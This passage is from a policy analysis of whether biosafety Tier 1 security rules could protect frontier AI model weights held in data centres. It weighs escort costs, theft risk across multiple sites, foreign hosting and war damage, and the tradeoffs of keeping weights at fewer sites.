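At $100,000 each, 83 escorts would cost $8.3 million a year, which is small compared with the value of the chips in a large AI data centre. Recruiting them would be harder than paying them, because people who can recognise a planted device or a suspicious command have skills that the operator also needs for repairs. The site could instead approve its regular technicians for unescorted access. Most of the visits in the table would then not need an escort, but the technicians could work alone beside the weights.

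Operators already escort visitors, but many of the people in this example wouldn't count as visitors under the operators' own rules. Microsoft gives temporary guests a badge marked "Escort Only" and lets authorised employees and contractors in with their own badges. A Tier 1 laboratory needs federal approval for such workers. AWS admits only employees it has verified as US citizens to its GovCloud data centres, which serve government customers. This is a partial precedent, but citizenship is much easier to check than suitability.

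### Every copy needs the same protection

A registration under the select agent regulations covers one physical location, where one Responsible Official can carry out the required duties. A developer that served its model from twelve data centres would need the equivalent of twelve registrations, each with its own security plan and yearly drill. If each site had an independent 2 per cent chance of a successful theft each year, the yearly chance of at least one theft would be about 22 per cent. But a real thief would look for the weakest site, so the risk could depend more on one careless partner than on the average security across sites.

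The developer also has to know where the copies are. When a laboratory moves an agent internally, it must have an approved person supervise the move and keep chain-of-custody documents. An engineer can copy weights to another data centre with one command, so a developer that doesn't keep a similar record may not know how many sites it has to guard.

In a shared data centre, the operator controls the fence, the guards and the cameras, while the developer controls the model and perhaps the encryption keys. The Tier 1 rule makes one registered organisation responsible for all of these. The developer could ask for the physical protections in its contract, but the operator may not want to reveal its guards' response times or let a customer's inspector in. The operator also may not control the whole building. Google, for example, designs and builds its own data centres but also keeps some of its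 servers in other companies' data centres.

At a site abroad, the police or soldiers who respond to an alarm answer to the host government. If that government wants to steal the model, the people who arrive within fifteen minutes may help it do so, and no contract can solve this problem. The developer could hire its own guards, but what they may do would depend on the host country's law.

War adds another risk. In March 2026, drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers and operators. Barriers that delay a thief do not protect against a drone. A strike could also destroy the fence and bring in unapproved firefighters and repair crews, so the operator would need a plan for quickly removing or erasing the drives.

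The United States has some influence over foreign sites because they need American chips. The deals it made in May 2025 to export advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia included strict security and reporting requirements for some buyers, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. A future deal could require a number of barriers and a response time, but someone would still have to check them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras with existing technology. They were writing about verifying treaties, but inspectors checking a security rule would also need the host government's consent.

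### What operators and critics could argue

An operator could argue that a Tier 1 rule for weights would mostly add paperwork, because the guards, cameras and controlled doors already exist. Some measures go beyond what pathogen laboratories have to do. Most Tier 1 laboratories don't need cameras, and the rule doesn't require them to screen people on the way out. Microsoft screens everyone for metal when they enter and leave the data-centre floor, which could catch someone carrying out a drive. AWS's *Perimeter Layer* describes gates staffed by security officers, with supervisors who watch them on camera.

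This is a strong argument about doors and fences, but it relies on the operators' descriptions of their own security. Outside auditors check some of the details. AWS states that they examine it against more than 2,600 requirements over the year, and that they may watch camera feeds and inspect entrances. But neither AWS nor Microsoft gives a response time in its public descriptions, and that is the part of the rule an outsider would most need to check. A public rule would at least require operators to measure it.

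Critics would worry less about the cost than about false reassurance. Suppose an inspector visits the invented site and finds four barriers, a working alarm, approved staff, escorts and a guard at the gate, so the site passes every physical clause. A hacker in another country then uses a stolen administrator's password to copy the weights. Nothing the inspector checked would have stopped the theft, but a customer or insurer who saw the certificate might have assumed that the model was safe.

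The Foundation for American Innovation similarly concluded that the most widely used computer security standards were not designed for AI training. Many of them focus on traffic entering and leaving a data centre, but most traffic in a training cluster moves between machines inside it, often too fast for ordinary monitoring tools. The standards also do not adequately cover checkpoints, the portable copies of the weights that developers save during training so that they can restart after a fault. Because the Tier 1 rule was written for freezers, it would miss even more than these standards do.

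The critics make a persuasive case against using the Tier 1 rule alone, but they don't show that its physical controls are useless. A network standard would be just as incomplete without them, and Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building and the staff to a related initiative. Regulators could reduce the risk of false reassurance by requiring both physical and network controls before anyone could call a site secure.

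### Keeping the weights in fewer places

A developer could make the rule easier to meet by keeping its weights at a few sites it knows well. It would then have fewer guard forces to test and fewer host governments to trust. It would still need nearly as many escorts, because the number of repairs depends on the number of machines, and that would stay about the same.

It might even need more. AWS keeps enough spare capacity for its core applications that the other data centres can take over the traffic if one fails. A service spread over twelve equal sites needs only 9 per cent more capacity than its customers use, since eleven sites must be able to carry the whole load, while a service with two sites needs twice as much as its customers use.

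| Sites that hold the weights | Capacity needed to survive losing one site | Chance of at least one theft a year, at 2% per site |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.09 times demand | 22% |
| 6 | 1.2 times | 11% |
| 3 | 1.5 times | 6% |
| 2 | 2 times | 4% |

In this example, going from twelve sites to three would cut the risk by nearly three-quarters and require about 38 per cent more capacity. Going from three to two would require a further third more capacity and cut the risk by only two percentage points. The real benefit could be smaller because thieves would concentrate on the remaining sites, or larger if the developer spent the money it saved on protecting them.

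Distance from users would slow a chatbot only slightly, because light takes about a tenth of a second to travel 10,000 km through optical fibre and back, while a long answer takes many seconds to produce. But the developer might have to turn away customers who need their data to stay in their own country, or offer them a less sensitive model.

Confining the weights would hinder training more than serving text. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections around a group of chips, for example 128, so that the group can answer text requests but can't take part efficiently in a large training run spread over many groups. They proposed this to enforce a treaty, but it shows that such training needs more bandwidth between groups than serving text does. At 80 GB per chip, 128 chips hold about 10 TB, enough for the example model. A developer could put such a group in a few locked racks and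 treat them as the protected area. However, a large service would need many groups, each with its own copy of the weights, and training a frontier model would need far more chips in one place.

A developer could limit these costs by confining only its most dangerous models, much as Tier 1 covers only the most dangerous select agents. The government decides which agents qualify for Tier 1, but the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues lets each organisation set its own thresholds for models. A developer could therefore avoid the expense by deciding that none of its models is dangerous enough to confine.
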